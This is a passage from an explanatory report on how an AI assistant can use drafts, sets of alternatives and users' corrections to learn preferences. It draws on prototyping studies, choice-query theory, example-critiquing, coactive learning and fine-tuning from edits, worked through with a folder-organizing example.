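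With only one team using each method, the difference may reflect the people involved. The formal method also took about 25 percent more effort, and nobody recorded whether it saved work later. Still, exact writing could plausibly raise such questions, because the writer has to decide what happens in every case. People demonstrating a prototype tend to stick to ordinary use, which may be one reason the prototyping teams at UCLA scored poorly on robustness. A user looking at a draft folder tree is similarly unlikely to ask what will happen when two different files called "Contract final" end up in the same place. An assistant that worked through the rules for moving files would find the problem and could ask her.

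A precise specification can still describe the wrong system. Engineers on SHOLIS, a British system that gives the operating limits for helicopters on ships, wrote a formal specification and used mathematical proofs to check its consistency. The proofs found 16 percent of the faults recorded on the project. Tests of the complete system found another 21.5 percent, most of which came from mistakes in the requirements. Proofs that check whether requirements contradict each other can't detect a consistent requirement that isn't what the customer needs.

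Ravid and Berry (2000), in *A Method for Extracting and Stating Software Requirements*, describe the development of the Target Scene Generator, a simulator that produced infrared images of targets and decoys. Ravid was an engineer on the project. The customers had trouble saying what they needed because the system would completely change the way they worked, and they did not understand the developers' diagrams. After several failed attempts to complete the specification, the developers quickly built a prototype of the user interface, with user representatives taking part. The prototype exposed major misunderstandings and many contradictory requirements. The developers corrected these, threw the prototype away and started the real program from scratch.

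This is better evidence about missed wants than any of the comparisons of finished products, because the same people had already tried to specify the system and failed. Boehm's account of the slower system that TRW's users accepted is similar. But both accounts come from people who had worked on the projects or were promoting the method, and neither project had a comparison group. In the Target Scene Generator's case, another month of discussion might have cleared up some of the misunderstandings. Teams whose prototypes taught them nothing also have less reason to write about it, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Product-Development Practices That Work* warns that the most widely quoted evidence for newer development methods came from a few successful projects.

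Ravid and Berry also found that a prototype can leave people unsure what they have agreed to. During an official project review, Ravid used the prototype to answer questions about the system. A reviewer asked where this information was written down, and some of it was not written anywhere. A prototype may also do things that nobody intended, because the developers built it quickly or forgot to remove an abandoned feature. Ravid and Berry therefore recommend deciding beforehand which features a prototype is meant to show, and recording the decision. An assistant could do this in a sentence. For example, if it has thought about the top level of a folder tree but left the files inside in alphabetical order by default, it can tell the user so that she doesn't seem to have approved an order she never considered.

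### Several versions instead of one

Two experiments examined what happens when people make or see several versions. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) studied the people making them. Thirty-three participants, none of them professional designers, created web advertisements for a student-run design magazine. Each made five prototypes and then a final ad. The 17 in the serial group received a critique after every prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes before receiving any critiques, then two more before receiving the rest. Both groups had the same amount of time and received the same number of critiques, which an experimenter put together from a prepared list of about 50 comments.

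The researchers ran the final ads on the social network MySpace for 15 days. The parallel group's ads received 445.0 clicks per million showings, about 12 percent more than the serial group's 397.9. Four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals rated the ads without knowing which group had made them. The parallel group's ads averaged 24.4 points out of 50 and the serial group's 21.7. Participants in the parallel group also gained more confidence in their ability to design ads. Nearly half of the serial group described the feedback as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did.

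These differences are small, and the two measures of quality hardly agreed. The experts ranked one ad 32nd out of 33, but it had the fourth-highest click rate, although it did not mention the magazine. The experimenters who chose the critiques also knew which group each participant was in. To check for bias, two professionals who did not know about the groups compared the chosen critiques with random ones. They agreed moderately with the experimenters' choices, and about equally for both groups.

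Dow and colleagues suggest that the serial group kept refining one idea and so missed better ones. Independent raters found the parallel group's prototypes more varied, but people who made more varied prototypes did not get more clicks or better ratings for their ads. The benefit of working in parallel may have come from comparing several critiques at once, or from taking criticism less personally. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* (2022) also found that working in parallel led to more successful designs and wider exploration, though its participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits.

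Dow's experiment is evidence only about how prototyping affects the quality of the product. The magazine's wishes were in the written brief from the start, and its editors did not see any prototypes before judging the final ads, so they had no chance to discover that they wanted something else.

In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006) studied how people react to prototypes. They made three paper versions of a touch screen for controlling a home's heating and cooling. One had round dials, another drop-down lists and the third sliders on a timeline. A person moved the pieces of paper to imitate the system's responses. The 48 participants were all students or recent graduates. Of these, 36 tried one version each, 12 per version, and the other 12 tried all three before judging any.

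Participants rated the same design higher when they saw it alone than when they saw it as one of three. On a ten-point scale, the average rating fell from 9.08 to 8.13 for the round dials and from 7.92 to 6.89 for the sliders. The drop-down lists' average fell from 8.83 to 8.39, but this difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because participants already knew such lists from other software.

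Tohidi and colleagues also analysed video recordings of half the participants. Those who saw one design made on average about six positive comments and two negative ones. Those who saw three made about seven positive comments and twelve negative ones in total, or about four negative comments per design. None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it outright, but three of the 12 who saw all three designs rejected one of them.

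People shown a single design may have been polite about it because they assumed the researchers were committed to it, whereas three designs made it clear that the researchers had not decided. People may also have noticed faults only when another design did the same job better. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If politeness was the main cause, users might be more candid with an AI assistant than with a researcher in the room. But if people needed the comparison to notice faults, even a candid user's approval of a single folder tree would be weak evidence. The experiment also didn't test which ratings better predicted how people would feel after using the system for a while, although Tohidi and colleagues assume that the more critical ratings were better informed.

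Tohidi and colleagues expected that seeing three designs would prompt new ideas, but participants made no more substantial suggestions about a design when they had seen the others than when they had seen it alone. A few borrowed a feature from one design for another, such as showing the current temperature on the main screen. The researchers concluded that such tests identify problems but don't supply solutions, and suggested that people without design training may be reluctant to offer ideas in front of those who have it.

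## Choosing which draft to show, and how many

Participants in the study by Tohidi and colleagues criticized a design more freely when they saw it with two others, which is a reason to show the user more than one folder tree. Showing her only the trees the assistant thinks most likely to suit her can give her a worse choice and reveal less about what she wants.

### A set of drafts as a question

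A choice query is a question about which of several options someone prefers. If the assistant shows the user two folder trees and she picks one, she has answered a choice query, and she may also have finished the job, since she can keep the tree she picked. A set of drafts therefore has value both as an offer and as a question. These might seem to conflict, because a good offer contains trees she would be happy to use, while a good question might need stranger ones that reveal her tastes.

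An example shows how to calculate both values. Suppose the assistant thinks the user might look for files by client, by year, or both, and has three plans for organizing the folder. The table gives each plan's utility, a number for how well the plan suits each type of user.

| Plan | Searches by client (probability 0.40) | Searches by year (0.35) | Searches both ways (0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
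| A: group by client | 10 | 0 | 3 | 4.75 |
| B: group by year | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4.00 |
| C: clients, with years inside | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |

The last column is the average utility of a plan, weighted by the probability of each type:

$$EU(x) = \sum_{w} P(w)\, u(x, w)$$

Here $w$ is a type of user, $P(w)$ is its probability, and $u(x,w)$ is the utility of plan $x$ to that type. The expected utility of plan A is 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.75. If the assistant can show only one draft, it should show plan C.

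If it shows two, the user can take whichever she likes better. The value of a set $S$ as an offer is therefore the average utility of each type's favourite in the set, which is called the expected utility of selection:

$$EUS(S) = \sum_{w} P(w) \max_{x \in S} u(x, w)$$

For plans A and B, this is 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 = 8.25. Plans A and C score 7.60, and plans B and C score 7.40. The best pair leaves out plan C, even though C is the best single draft. Plan C is a compromise, which most users don't need when the set includes a plan that suits them exactly.

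The value of the set as a question depends on what the assistant does with the answer. Once the user has picked a draft, the assistant updates the probabilities and gives her the plan with the highest expected utility, which may be one she has not seen. The average result is the expected posterior utility:

$$EPU(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x \mid S)\, \max_{y} EU(y \mid x)$$

where $P(x \mid S)$ is the probability that she picks $x$ from the set, and $EU(y \mid x)$ is the expected utility of plan $y$ once she has done so. The expected value of information is the improvement over the best the assistant could do without asking, which here is 6.00.

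Suppose the assistant shows plans B and C. If the user picks B, the assistant can infer that she searches by year, and B is worth 10 to her. There is a 0.65 probability that she picks C, which would mean she searches either by client or both ways. Plan A would then have an expected utility of about 7.3, compared with 6 for plan C, so the assistant should give her plan A. Averaged over both answers, the expected utility of showing B and C is 8.25.

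| Pair shown | Value as an offer | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| A and C | 7.60 | 8.00 |
| B and C | 7.40 | 8.25 |

Showing plans B and C therefore teaches the assistant as much about what the user wants as showing plans A and B, but it gives her a worse set of options. If she picks plan C, the assistant has to follow up by giving her plan A to get the full value of the question. If she ends the conversation before then, she is left with the compromise, plan C.

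### Why the best offer is also a best question

The match between the two values for plans A and B follows from a theorem. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under general assumptions, the best set of options to offer is also a best choice query of the same size. They summarized the result in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011) and gave a full account, with proofs and examples, in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020).

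The theorem holds for any probabilities and utilities, and for sets of any size. But it assumes that the user has a fixed utility for every option and picks her favourite from the set without error. It also assumes that the assistant knows what the possible utilities are and how likely each one is.

The proof rests on two comparisons. A set of drafts is always worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as an offer, because the assistant can always give the user the draft she picked. It gives her a different plan only if it expects that plan to suit her better.

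The other comparison involves replacing the drafts in a set. For each draft the user might pick, the assistant works out which plan it would give her in response, and puts that plan in the draft's place. Plans B and C become plans B and A, because the assistant would respond to a choice of C by giving her A. When the assistant uses the original set as a question, it assigns her one of these replacement plans on the basis of her answer. When it offers her the replacements directly, she chooses for herself, and she can't do worse that way. If $T(S)$ is the set of replacements, then

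$$EUS(T(S)) \ge EPU(S) \ge EUS(S)$$

No question can be worth more than the best offer of the same size. If one were, replacing its drafts would produce an offer worth at least as much as the question, and so worth more than the best offer, which is impossible. The best offer is also worth at least as much when it is used as a question.

It also follows that when the user picks a draft from the best set, no other plan has a higher expected utility for her, given what the assistant now knows. The assistant can let her decide when to stop. It gains nothing by asking about plans it could not carry out, because replacing them with feasible ones never makes the question less valuable.

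Viappiani and Boutilier use an example with four laptops to show why offering the top-ranked options can be a mistake. One type of buyer cares only about speed and the other only about battery life, and both are equally likely. The two moderate laptops have the highest individual expected utility, 0.55 each, but offering both gives an expected utility of only 0.60. Offering the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life gives 1.00.

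The theorem also makes good questions easier to compute, since the assistant can search for the best offer without working out its response to every possible answer. In Viappiani and Boutilier's test with 187 options, finding the best question directly took 1,815 seconds, and finding the best offer took 405. Starting from a reasonable set and repeatedly replacing its options, as in the proof, took 0.15 seconds, though this shortcut can produce a set that isn't quite the best.

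### Users who pick the wrong draft

A user in a hurry may pick a draft that suits her less well than another. Viappiani and Boutilier model such errors in two ways. In the simpler model, she picks each of the less suitable options with the same small probability. The theorem then holds almost unchanged. The best offer of up to a given number of options is also a best question of up to that number.

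Errors can still change which drafts are best to show. If the user picks the wrong folder plan one time in ten, plans A and B remain the best pair, with a value of about 7.48. If she picks wrongly one time in four, A and C do better, at 6.49 compared with 6.31 for A and B. A mistake between A and B can leave her with a plan worth nothing to her, so replacing B with C, the compromise, now reduces the expected loss from mistakes.

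In their other, more realistic model, the closer two options are in value, the more likely the user is to confuse them. The best offer is then guaranteed only to be nearly the best question, but the possible loss is small. For pairs, it is at most a utility difference so small that a user choosing between two options that far apart would be wrong 43 percent of the time. In an example with very noisy answers, the best offer and the best question were different pairs, but there was little to gain from asking at all, since even the best question raised the expected result only from 0.55 to 0.57.

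Users' errors also limit how many drafts are worth showing. An extra draft can't make the offer worse if the user always picks her favourite, but if she sometimes picks wrongly, she might take a weak draft by mistake. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated people who sometimes made such mistakes when choosing from a database of 187 student rentals. The value of the offer rose until the set contained eight homes, then slowly fell as more were added.

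### What the theorem leaves out

Neither this simulation nor the theorem accounts for the time users spend reading drafts. In the folder example, one draft is worth 6.00, the best two are worth 8.25, and all three are worth 9.00. The third draft adds only 0.75, so the assistant should stop at two if the burden of reading a third outweighs that gain. The gains also shrink when the assistant is already fairly sure what the user wants. If the probability that she searches by client were 0.90, with 0.05 for each of the other types, plan A alone would be worth 9.15 and the best pair 9.65. A second draft would then add only 0.50, so it would be worth showing only if she could judge it quickly.

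The theorem also values a question only by the recommendation that immediately follows the answer. If the assistant can ask several questions, showing a less informative set first might lead to a better question later. The folder example is too small to show this, because any of the three pairs, followed by a suitable second pair, identifies the user's type and leads to 9.00. The first pair still matters if she might leave after one round.

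Assuming that preferences are fixed is a more serious problem when users haven't yet formed the preference in question. A user who has never thought about searching by year may start to like the idea because she was shown plan B, so her answer partly reflects the assistant's choice of drafts. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct preferences while deciding, and say they use utilities as a methodological convenience. An assistant can't use the theorem to decide whether to show such a user plan B or leave it out.

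The theorem compares choice queries only with other choice queries of the same size, so it doesn't show that drafts are better than clarifying questions. Suppose the assistant asked, "Do you look for files by client, by year, or both?" and the user answered correctly. The assistant could then give each type of user her best plan, for an average of 9.00, which is more than any pair of drafts can achieve in one round. Drafts are better when the user would struggle to answer that question but could easily pick a tree.

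She might also want to reject every option, but in the model she has to pick one. A user who searches both ways therefore takes plan A, which is worth only 3 to her. If she could answer "neither", and did so only when both plans suited her badly, the assistant would know to show her plan C. Showing plans A and B would then be worth 9.00 as a question.

The largest practical difficulty is the table of utilities. A shop can list its laptops and estimate what different buyers care about, but an assistant that writes its own drafts has no such catalogue, and any probabilities it uses will be rough guesses. Viappiani and Boutilier also proved a version of the theorem for choosing the set with the smallest worst-case loss, which needs no probabilities. This method also selects plans A and B, and the most any type of user can lose is 3 points, when someone who searches both ways gets plan A instead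 of plan C. But it still needs the utilities and cannot easily allow for mistaken answers.

### Shopping by example and critique

Some earlier recommender systems used example-critiquing, in which the system shows an example, the user says what is wrong with it, and the system uses this to find another. Among those that planned travel, ATA deliberately included options with extreme values on some feature, and SmartClient became part of a commercial tool for business travellers. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) explain how such systems work in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* and report their own tests with students looking for housing.

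They give the example of a student who wants a cheap, unfurnished home within ten minutes of the university, but at first mentions only the price. These are four of the seven homes available:

| Home | Monthly rent in Swiss francs | Minutes to the university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 400 | 17 | Yes |
| Cheaper apartment | 600 | 14 | No |
| Studio | 600 | 5 | No |
| Dearer apartment | 800 | 7 | No |

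A simple system shows the home most similar to the current one that also fixes the latest complaint. It starts with the room. The student objects to the furniture, so it shows her the cheaper apartment. She says this is too far away, so it shows her the more expensive apartment. She says that costs too much, so it goes back to the cheaper one. This could repeat indefinitely, and she would never see the studio, the home she would like best. A system that keeps track of all her criticisms shows her the studio as soon as she has mentioned the furniture and the distance.

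Viappiani and colleagues also use this example to show how a question can mislead. The system might begin by asking whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She may have no preference, but she wants somewhere unfurnished and thinks apartments usually are, so she answers "an apartment", which steers the system away from the studio. They call such an answer a means objective, something a person asks for because she thinks it will get her what she wants. The folder user might similarly say "by year" when all she wants is to keep old contracts out of the way.

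Users can only criticize features that they notice. Someone looking for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only models that weigh about three kilograms, and never think to say that she would like a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore show suggestions alongside the best matches. They choose options that would probably become the best if the user added one more preference. For the student who has mentioned only price, the studio is a good suggestion because it becomes a sensible choice if she also cares about furniture, distance or having a studio. Plan B is worth showing for a similar reason, since it is a poor choice on its own but excellent for one type of user.

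In simulations, this method revealed far more hidden preferences than random, extreme or merely varied suggestions. This was partly built into the simulations, because the simulated users stated a hidden preference whenever they saw an option that would be best once that preference was counted, so the tests with people are more informative.

In the winter of 2004–2005, Viappiani and colleagues put two versions of a housing search tool online. One showed the six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Among the 63 active users whose records they analysed, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences during the search, compared with 0.64 for those who did not, although both groups went through about three rounds. Since both versions showed six homes at a time, the difference came from the choice of examples rather than their number.

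People who state more preferences do not necessarily find a better home. To test whether they did, 40 students in a supervised study used both versions of the tool, one after the other, and then looked through all 100 homes to choose their favourite. Of those who started without suggestions, 45 percent had found their favourite with that version, and 80 percent had after using the version with suggestions. Of those who started with suggestions, 72 percent had found it with that version, and 67 percent had after using the plain version.

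The rise from 45 to 80 percent probably overstates the benefit, because those students were searching for the second time and had learned what was available. Comparing the two groups' first searches avoids this problem and gives figures of 45 and 72 percent. With about 20 students in each group, this difference could still be due to chance. But the second group did no better on another search, so practice alone seems unlikely to explain the first group's improvement. The students also knew what kind of thing they wanted, and most had searched for housing in the area before. Someone who doesn't yet know what they want might respond to suggestions differently.

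### Outlines, excerpts and test runs

Every example in these systems was a complete, existing product. An assistant has to make its drafts and can choose to make only part of the result. Suppose the folder user also asks for a short guide telling her colleagues where to file things. The assistant could outline the guide in six headings or write one finished paragraph about contracts. The outline would let her judge the scope, and she might notice that photographs are missing. But she couldn't tell from the headings whether the guide will be friendly or formal, or how much it will explain. The finished paragraph would show her the tone and depth, but she couldn't tell from it that the guide leaves out photographs.

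Petridis and colleagues make this distinction in their proposals for long projects. For a literature review, they suggest that the assistant use a list of themes to check the scope and one full paragraph to check the depth and tone. They also propose a test run, a small version of the whole job, to check how the assistant will work. The user might see that the assistant collected papers and then wrote an outline without grouping the papers into themes, and add that step to her instructions.

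The proposals grew out of instructions that 16 participants wrote for a colleague and for an AI system, with 20 minutes for each. The instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for a colleague, and were more rigid, with detailed lists of what to produce and points at which the AI had to stop and report. Participants worried that it would "steamroll right ahead" with a misunderstanding, and one compared instructing it to steering a rover on Mars, where each command takes 18 minutes to arrive.

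These fears help explain why participants might welcome an early draft. But Petridis and colleagues did not build or test any of their proposals, so nobody can tell from their work whether an excerpt reveals a wrong tone sooner than a question would, or whether users would bother to watch a test run.

The form of a draft should depend on what the assistant is unsure about. Polishing a paragraph wastes effort if the assistant doesn't yet know which topics the guide should cover, but an outline reveals almost nothing when the topics are obvious and the assistant can't tell how colleagues like to be addressed. The choice of excerpt or test run matters too. A test on a client with ten neatly named invoices will probably go well however the assistant works, while one on a client with linked spreadsheets, duplicate contracts and unlabelled photographs would show much more about how it handles problems.

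A user can compare three outlines in the time it takes to read one long excerpt, so it makes sense to show several versions while the drafts are still short. In an experiment by Dow and colleagues, people who made several advertisements before getting feedback did slightly better, which gives some support to starting with variety. Kim and colleagues' system, DiscoverLLM, alternates between offering several options and developing a single draft.

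Petridis and colleagues also describe how the assistant might prepare alternatives for one decision in the middle of a job. While writing the literature review, it finds relevant papers that have not yet been formally published, and does not know whether to include them. It could stop and ask, but they suggest that it might also prepare two possible storylines for the review, one with these papers and one without, so that the user can see what difference they make. This is a choice query about a single decision, which the user can answer without comparing two complete reviews.

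### Marking assumptions in a draft

Ravid and Berry's advice to record which features a prototype is meant to show applies to drafts as well. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the assistant also leave comments in its drafts to direct the user's attention to where it is uncertain. A comment could also mention an alternative, which they hope would make the user less likely to fixate on the first version.

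A comment beside every folder would be as tiring as a long list of questions, so the assistant has to choose which assumptions to mark. It can compare them by value of information: marking an assumption is worth roughly the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the loss if nobody corrects it, provided that the user reads the comment and knows the answer. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure that it may delete older copies of contracts, but a mistake would lose 40 points. Marking that assumption is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. If it has only a 50 percent chance of being right about the order of the photographs, but a mistake would lose 1 point, marking that assumption is worth 0.5 points. The assistant should mark the deletion first, even though it is much more confident about it.

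The comment should name the assumption and what would change if it were wrong. "I assumed that only the latest copy of each contract matters, so this plan deletes 60 older ones" gives the user something specific to correct, whereas "Please check the contracts" leaves her to work out what might be wrong. Petridis and colleagues also suggest that drafts include controls, so that users can change them directly instead of describing each change. Here, the assistant could add a button for keeping the older copies.

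## Learning from the user's corrections

A correction usually concerns one part of a draft, and the assistant has to work out what it implies for the rest. Suppose the draft folder tree has 30 clients at the top level. The user drags Harbour Museum, a client whose project ended last year, into a new folder called "Archive" and leaves no comment.

The user may have made this edit for at least three reasons. She may want all finished projects out of the way, in which case the assistant should archive the other eleven. She may find a list of 30 folders too long and have begun shortening it with one she rarely opens. If so, the assistant should group small clients together, including some with current work. Or the company may be in a dispute with the museum, and she wants its files left alone until the dispute ends. In that case, the assistant should move nothing else.

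If the assistant archived the other eleven projects and she didn't object, it still wouldn't know whether she disliked old work or long lists, because archiving also shortens the list. It would learn more by offering two folder trees, one that archives finished projects and one that groups small clients, and letting her reject both. It could also ask why she moved the folder. She probably knows in this case, although Wilson's experiments suggest that the reasons people give are less reliable when they concern taste.

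### What each kind of correction reveals

| Correction | What the assistant can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | She prefers her version to the draft | Why she changed it, and how far the change should extend |
| Comment | She noticed something and cared enough to mention it | Whether doing what she asks would satisfy her |
| Choice among versions | She likes one version better than the others shown | Which feature decided it, and whether she likes any of them much |
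| Undo | She prefers the earlier state to the result of the trial | Whether she disliked the idea or the way it turned out |
| Rejection | The draft is unacceptable | What would be acceptable |
| Silence | Very little, unless the assistant knows that she looked | Whether she is satisfied, busy or has given up |

An assistant can easily misread an undo. A user who reverses a move because it broke the links in a spreadsheet may still want the new arrangement. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers working with AI coding agents, similarly distinguishes rejections, in which a user reverts or refuses the agent's work, from failure reports, in which she says that the work is broken. After a failure report, the assistant should usually keep its view of what the user wants and repair the result.

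The design of the undo command also affects how much the assistant can learn. If one button reverses all four hundred file moves, the assistant can't tell which of them she minded. It can tell when she is able to reverse single steps, as Teitelman's users could, because she will undo the move she disliked. She may also use undo to switch back and forth between two arrangements and compare them, so the assistant should wait to see what she does next before treating an undo as a refusal.

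### Coactive learning

In coactive learning, the system proposes a result, the user returns a somewhat better one, and the system adjusts its estimate of her preferences. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced the method in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), using a film service as one example. If it recommends one film and the customer rents another, she has shown that she prefers the second, though she might have liked a third even more.

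The method describes each possible result $y$ for a task $x$ by a list of numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$. It assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of these features, $U(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where the system does not know the true weights $w_*$. In round $t$, the system shows the result $y_t$ that scores highest under its current weights $w_t$. The user returns an improved version $\bar{y}_t$, and the system adds the difference in features to its weights:

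$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

Suppose the assistant rates folder trees from 0 to 4 on how well they group files by client, how shallow they are, and how fully they separate finished work. Its current weights are (2, 1, 0), so separating finished work does not affect a tree's score. The user's true weights are (2, 1, 2). The assistant shows the tree with the highest score, and the user moves half of the finished projects into an archive, which makes the tree slightly deeper.

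| Tree | Features | Assistant's score before | Assistant's score after | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's draft | (4, 2, 0) | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| The user's edited version | (4, 1, 2) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| A tree that archives all finished work | (3, 1, 4) | 7 | 14 | 15 |

Her version differs from the draft by (0, −1, 2), so the new weights are (2, 0, 2). If the same trees were available for the next job, the assistant would now show the one that archives all finished work, which is the best of the three, though she never proposed it. The assistant has also wrongly stopped giving any weight to shallowness, because her archive happened to add a level. If it later shows her a tree that is too deep and she flattens it, the same rule will raise that weight again.

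Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of a correction by comparing her improvement with the largest one possible. If $y_t^*$ is the best available result, they assume that

$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \ge \alpha \left( U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t) \right) - \xi_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed share between 0 and 1, and $\xi_t$ is the amount by which a poor correction falls short of that share. In the example, the user gained 3 points out of a possible 5, so the condition holds with $\alpha$ = 0.6 and no shortfall. The system does not need the value of $\alpha$.

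Regret is the utility lost by showing $y_t$ when the best result was available. After $T$ rounds, the average regret satisfies

$$REG_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha \sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ is the greatest possible length of a feature list, treated as a vector, and $\lVert w_* \rVert$ is the length of the true weights. If every correction achieves the share $\alpha$, the first term is zero and the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of corrections grows.

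The proof shows why the user never has to supply the best answer. Each correction adds its feature difference to the weights, and the dot product of that difference with the true weights $w_*$ is the utility she gained. If the weights start at zero, $w_{T+1} \cdot w_*$ therefore equals her total improvement after $T$ rounds. The system always shows the result it currently scores highest, so her version never scores higher than the draft under the current weights. This limits how quickly the weights can grow, and their length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.

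The product $w_{T+1} \cdot w_*$ can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so her total improvement is at most $2R\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w_* \rVert$, and her average improvement per round must shrink as $T$ grows. If she always makes at least a share $\alpha$ of the possible improvement, the average possible improvement must shrink too, so the drafts must, on average, get close to the best.

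This guarantee can be weak in practice. In the folder example $R$ is about 5.1, $\lVert w_* \rVert$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, so the limit on average regret is about $51/\sqrt{T}$. After 100 jobs the limit would still be 5.1 points, slightly more than the 5 points lost on the first draft, and reducing it to half a point would take about 10,000 jobs. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no coactive method can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. Their simulations gave better results than the limit guarantees. With feedback calculated from a database of film ratings, regret had fallen substantially after tens of recommendations, even when the corrections were only moderately good.

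To see whether real people provide usable improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims analysed records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. They took the first list of results for each question and moved everything the student had clicked to the top. According to five assessors' relevance rankings, the new list was better than the original in about 60 percent of cases and worse in about 10 percent. In most of the other cases the lists were identical, because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. They note that a system can easily detect these cases and leave them out. Some students had seen Google's top ten results in reverse order, and their clicks still gave accurate preferences.

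Later work applied the idea to other kinds of correction. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) studied experts who can make only small, local improvements, and tried to minimize the effort those experts spend on corrections over time. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), a paper on teaching robots, derived the same update rule from a more general method.

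However, the rule can adjust only the weights of the features it has. If the user archives Harbour Museum because of a dispute and the assistant has no feature for disputes, the update will instead raise the weight on keeping finished work apart.

### Preferences written in words

A language model can describe a preference without a fixed list of features. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability in CIPHER, a method that lets a writing assistant learn from edits without retraining the underlying model. After the user edits a text, CIPHER prompts a language model to infer the preference that best explains the changes. It stores the inferred preference, such as "bullet points, brief", with a numerical representation of the task. For a new task, it retrieves the preferences inferred from the most similar earlier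 tasks, combines them and adds the result to the assistant's instructions.

Gao and colleagues score a draft by its edit distance from the user's version, which is the smallest number of words or word fragments she would have to insert, delete or replace. Changing "Dear Sir" to "Hi Tom" takes about two replacements. They aim to keep the total edit distance low over many tasks. Edit distance is easy to measure, but it ignores how much each change matters. Moving a paragraph to improve the flow adds far more to the total than correcting one digit in a bank account number.

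Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 tasks each. GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. For example, emails to friends should be informal, with no closing, and reports to superiors should be structured, with a professional greeting. The assistant had to infer the type of document from the text. CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those from the methods they compared it with.

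CIPHER treats a very small edit, or none, as confirming the preference it used. This assumption held in the experiment because of how the user was simulated. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 always changed something when they asked it to edit directly, so they had it first check whether each draft met the hidden preference and edit only if it did not. Real users in a hurry may send an email they dislike without editing it.

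Writing a preference down helps because the user can read it. If the assistant shows her the preference "archives finished projects" after the Harbour Museum edit, she can delete it or change it to "archives projects in dispute".

### Three ways to train on an edit

Developers can also use edits to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that the same edit can serve as three kinds of training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the user's version. In preference training, for which they used direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns only that the user's version is better than the original, which is also all that coactive learning assumes. The third approach treats edit distance as a penalty and trains the model to reduce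 it.

Imitating the user's version works well if she usually fixes everything, but the model also learns any faults she leaves in. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest chance that she turns a draft into the best response in one edit, and let $D$ measure how far the original model's responses are from the best ones. Misra and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, their guarantee for imitation leaves a possible gap of up to a constant times

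$$(1-\gamma)\,D$$

The gap disappears if the user always supplies the best response, but may be large if she makes only a few changes at a time. The guarantee for preference training has no such gap, but it requires the logged drafts and edits to cover the kinds of response that the trained model might produce. It also assumes that users are more likely to turn a worse response into a better one than the reverse. Learning from cost is most promising when the cost follows a simple pattern.

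Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on versions of Gao's two tasks, but left out learning from cost because it was difficult to implement. They trained models separately on edits from two users simulated by a language model. The "strong" user applied every hidden preference, while the "weak" user applied only some of them each time. The "combined training" method used imitation and preference training together on one model. The "switching" method kept the separately trained models and learned during the test which one's responses needed the least editing. The table gives the average edit distance over 200 test tasks, divided by the length of the model's response, so lower is better.

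| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference training | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined training | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation roughly halved the editing needed for summaries when the training edits were thorough, but hardly helped when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Preference training did best on emails, but when it used the strong user's edits, the summaries were worse than those produced without training. Combined training did best on summaries but barely helped with emails when it used the weak user's edits.

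Misra and colleagues favour switching because its largest shortfall from the best method in any column was, on average, smaller than any other method's. But the average was 0.159 for switching and 0.161 for combined training, a difference well within the variation between runs. The main results were similar when a different language model played the user at test time. They have not tested the methods with people, so nobody knows whether real editors are more like the strong user or the weak one.

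### How often programmers push back

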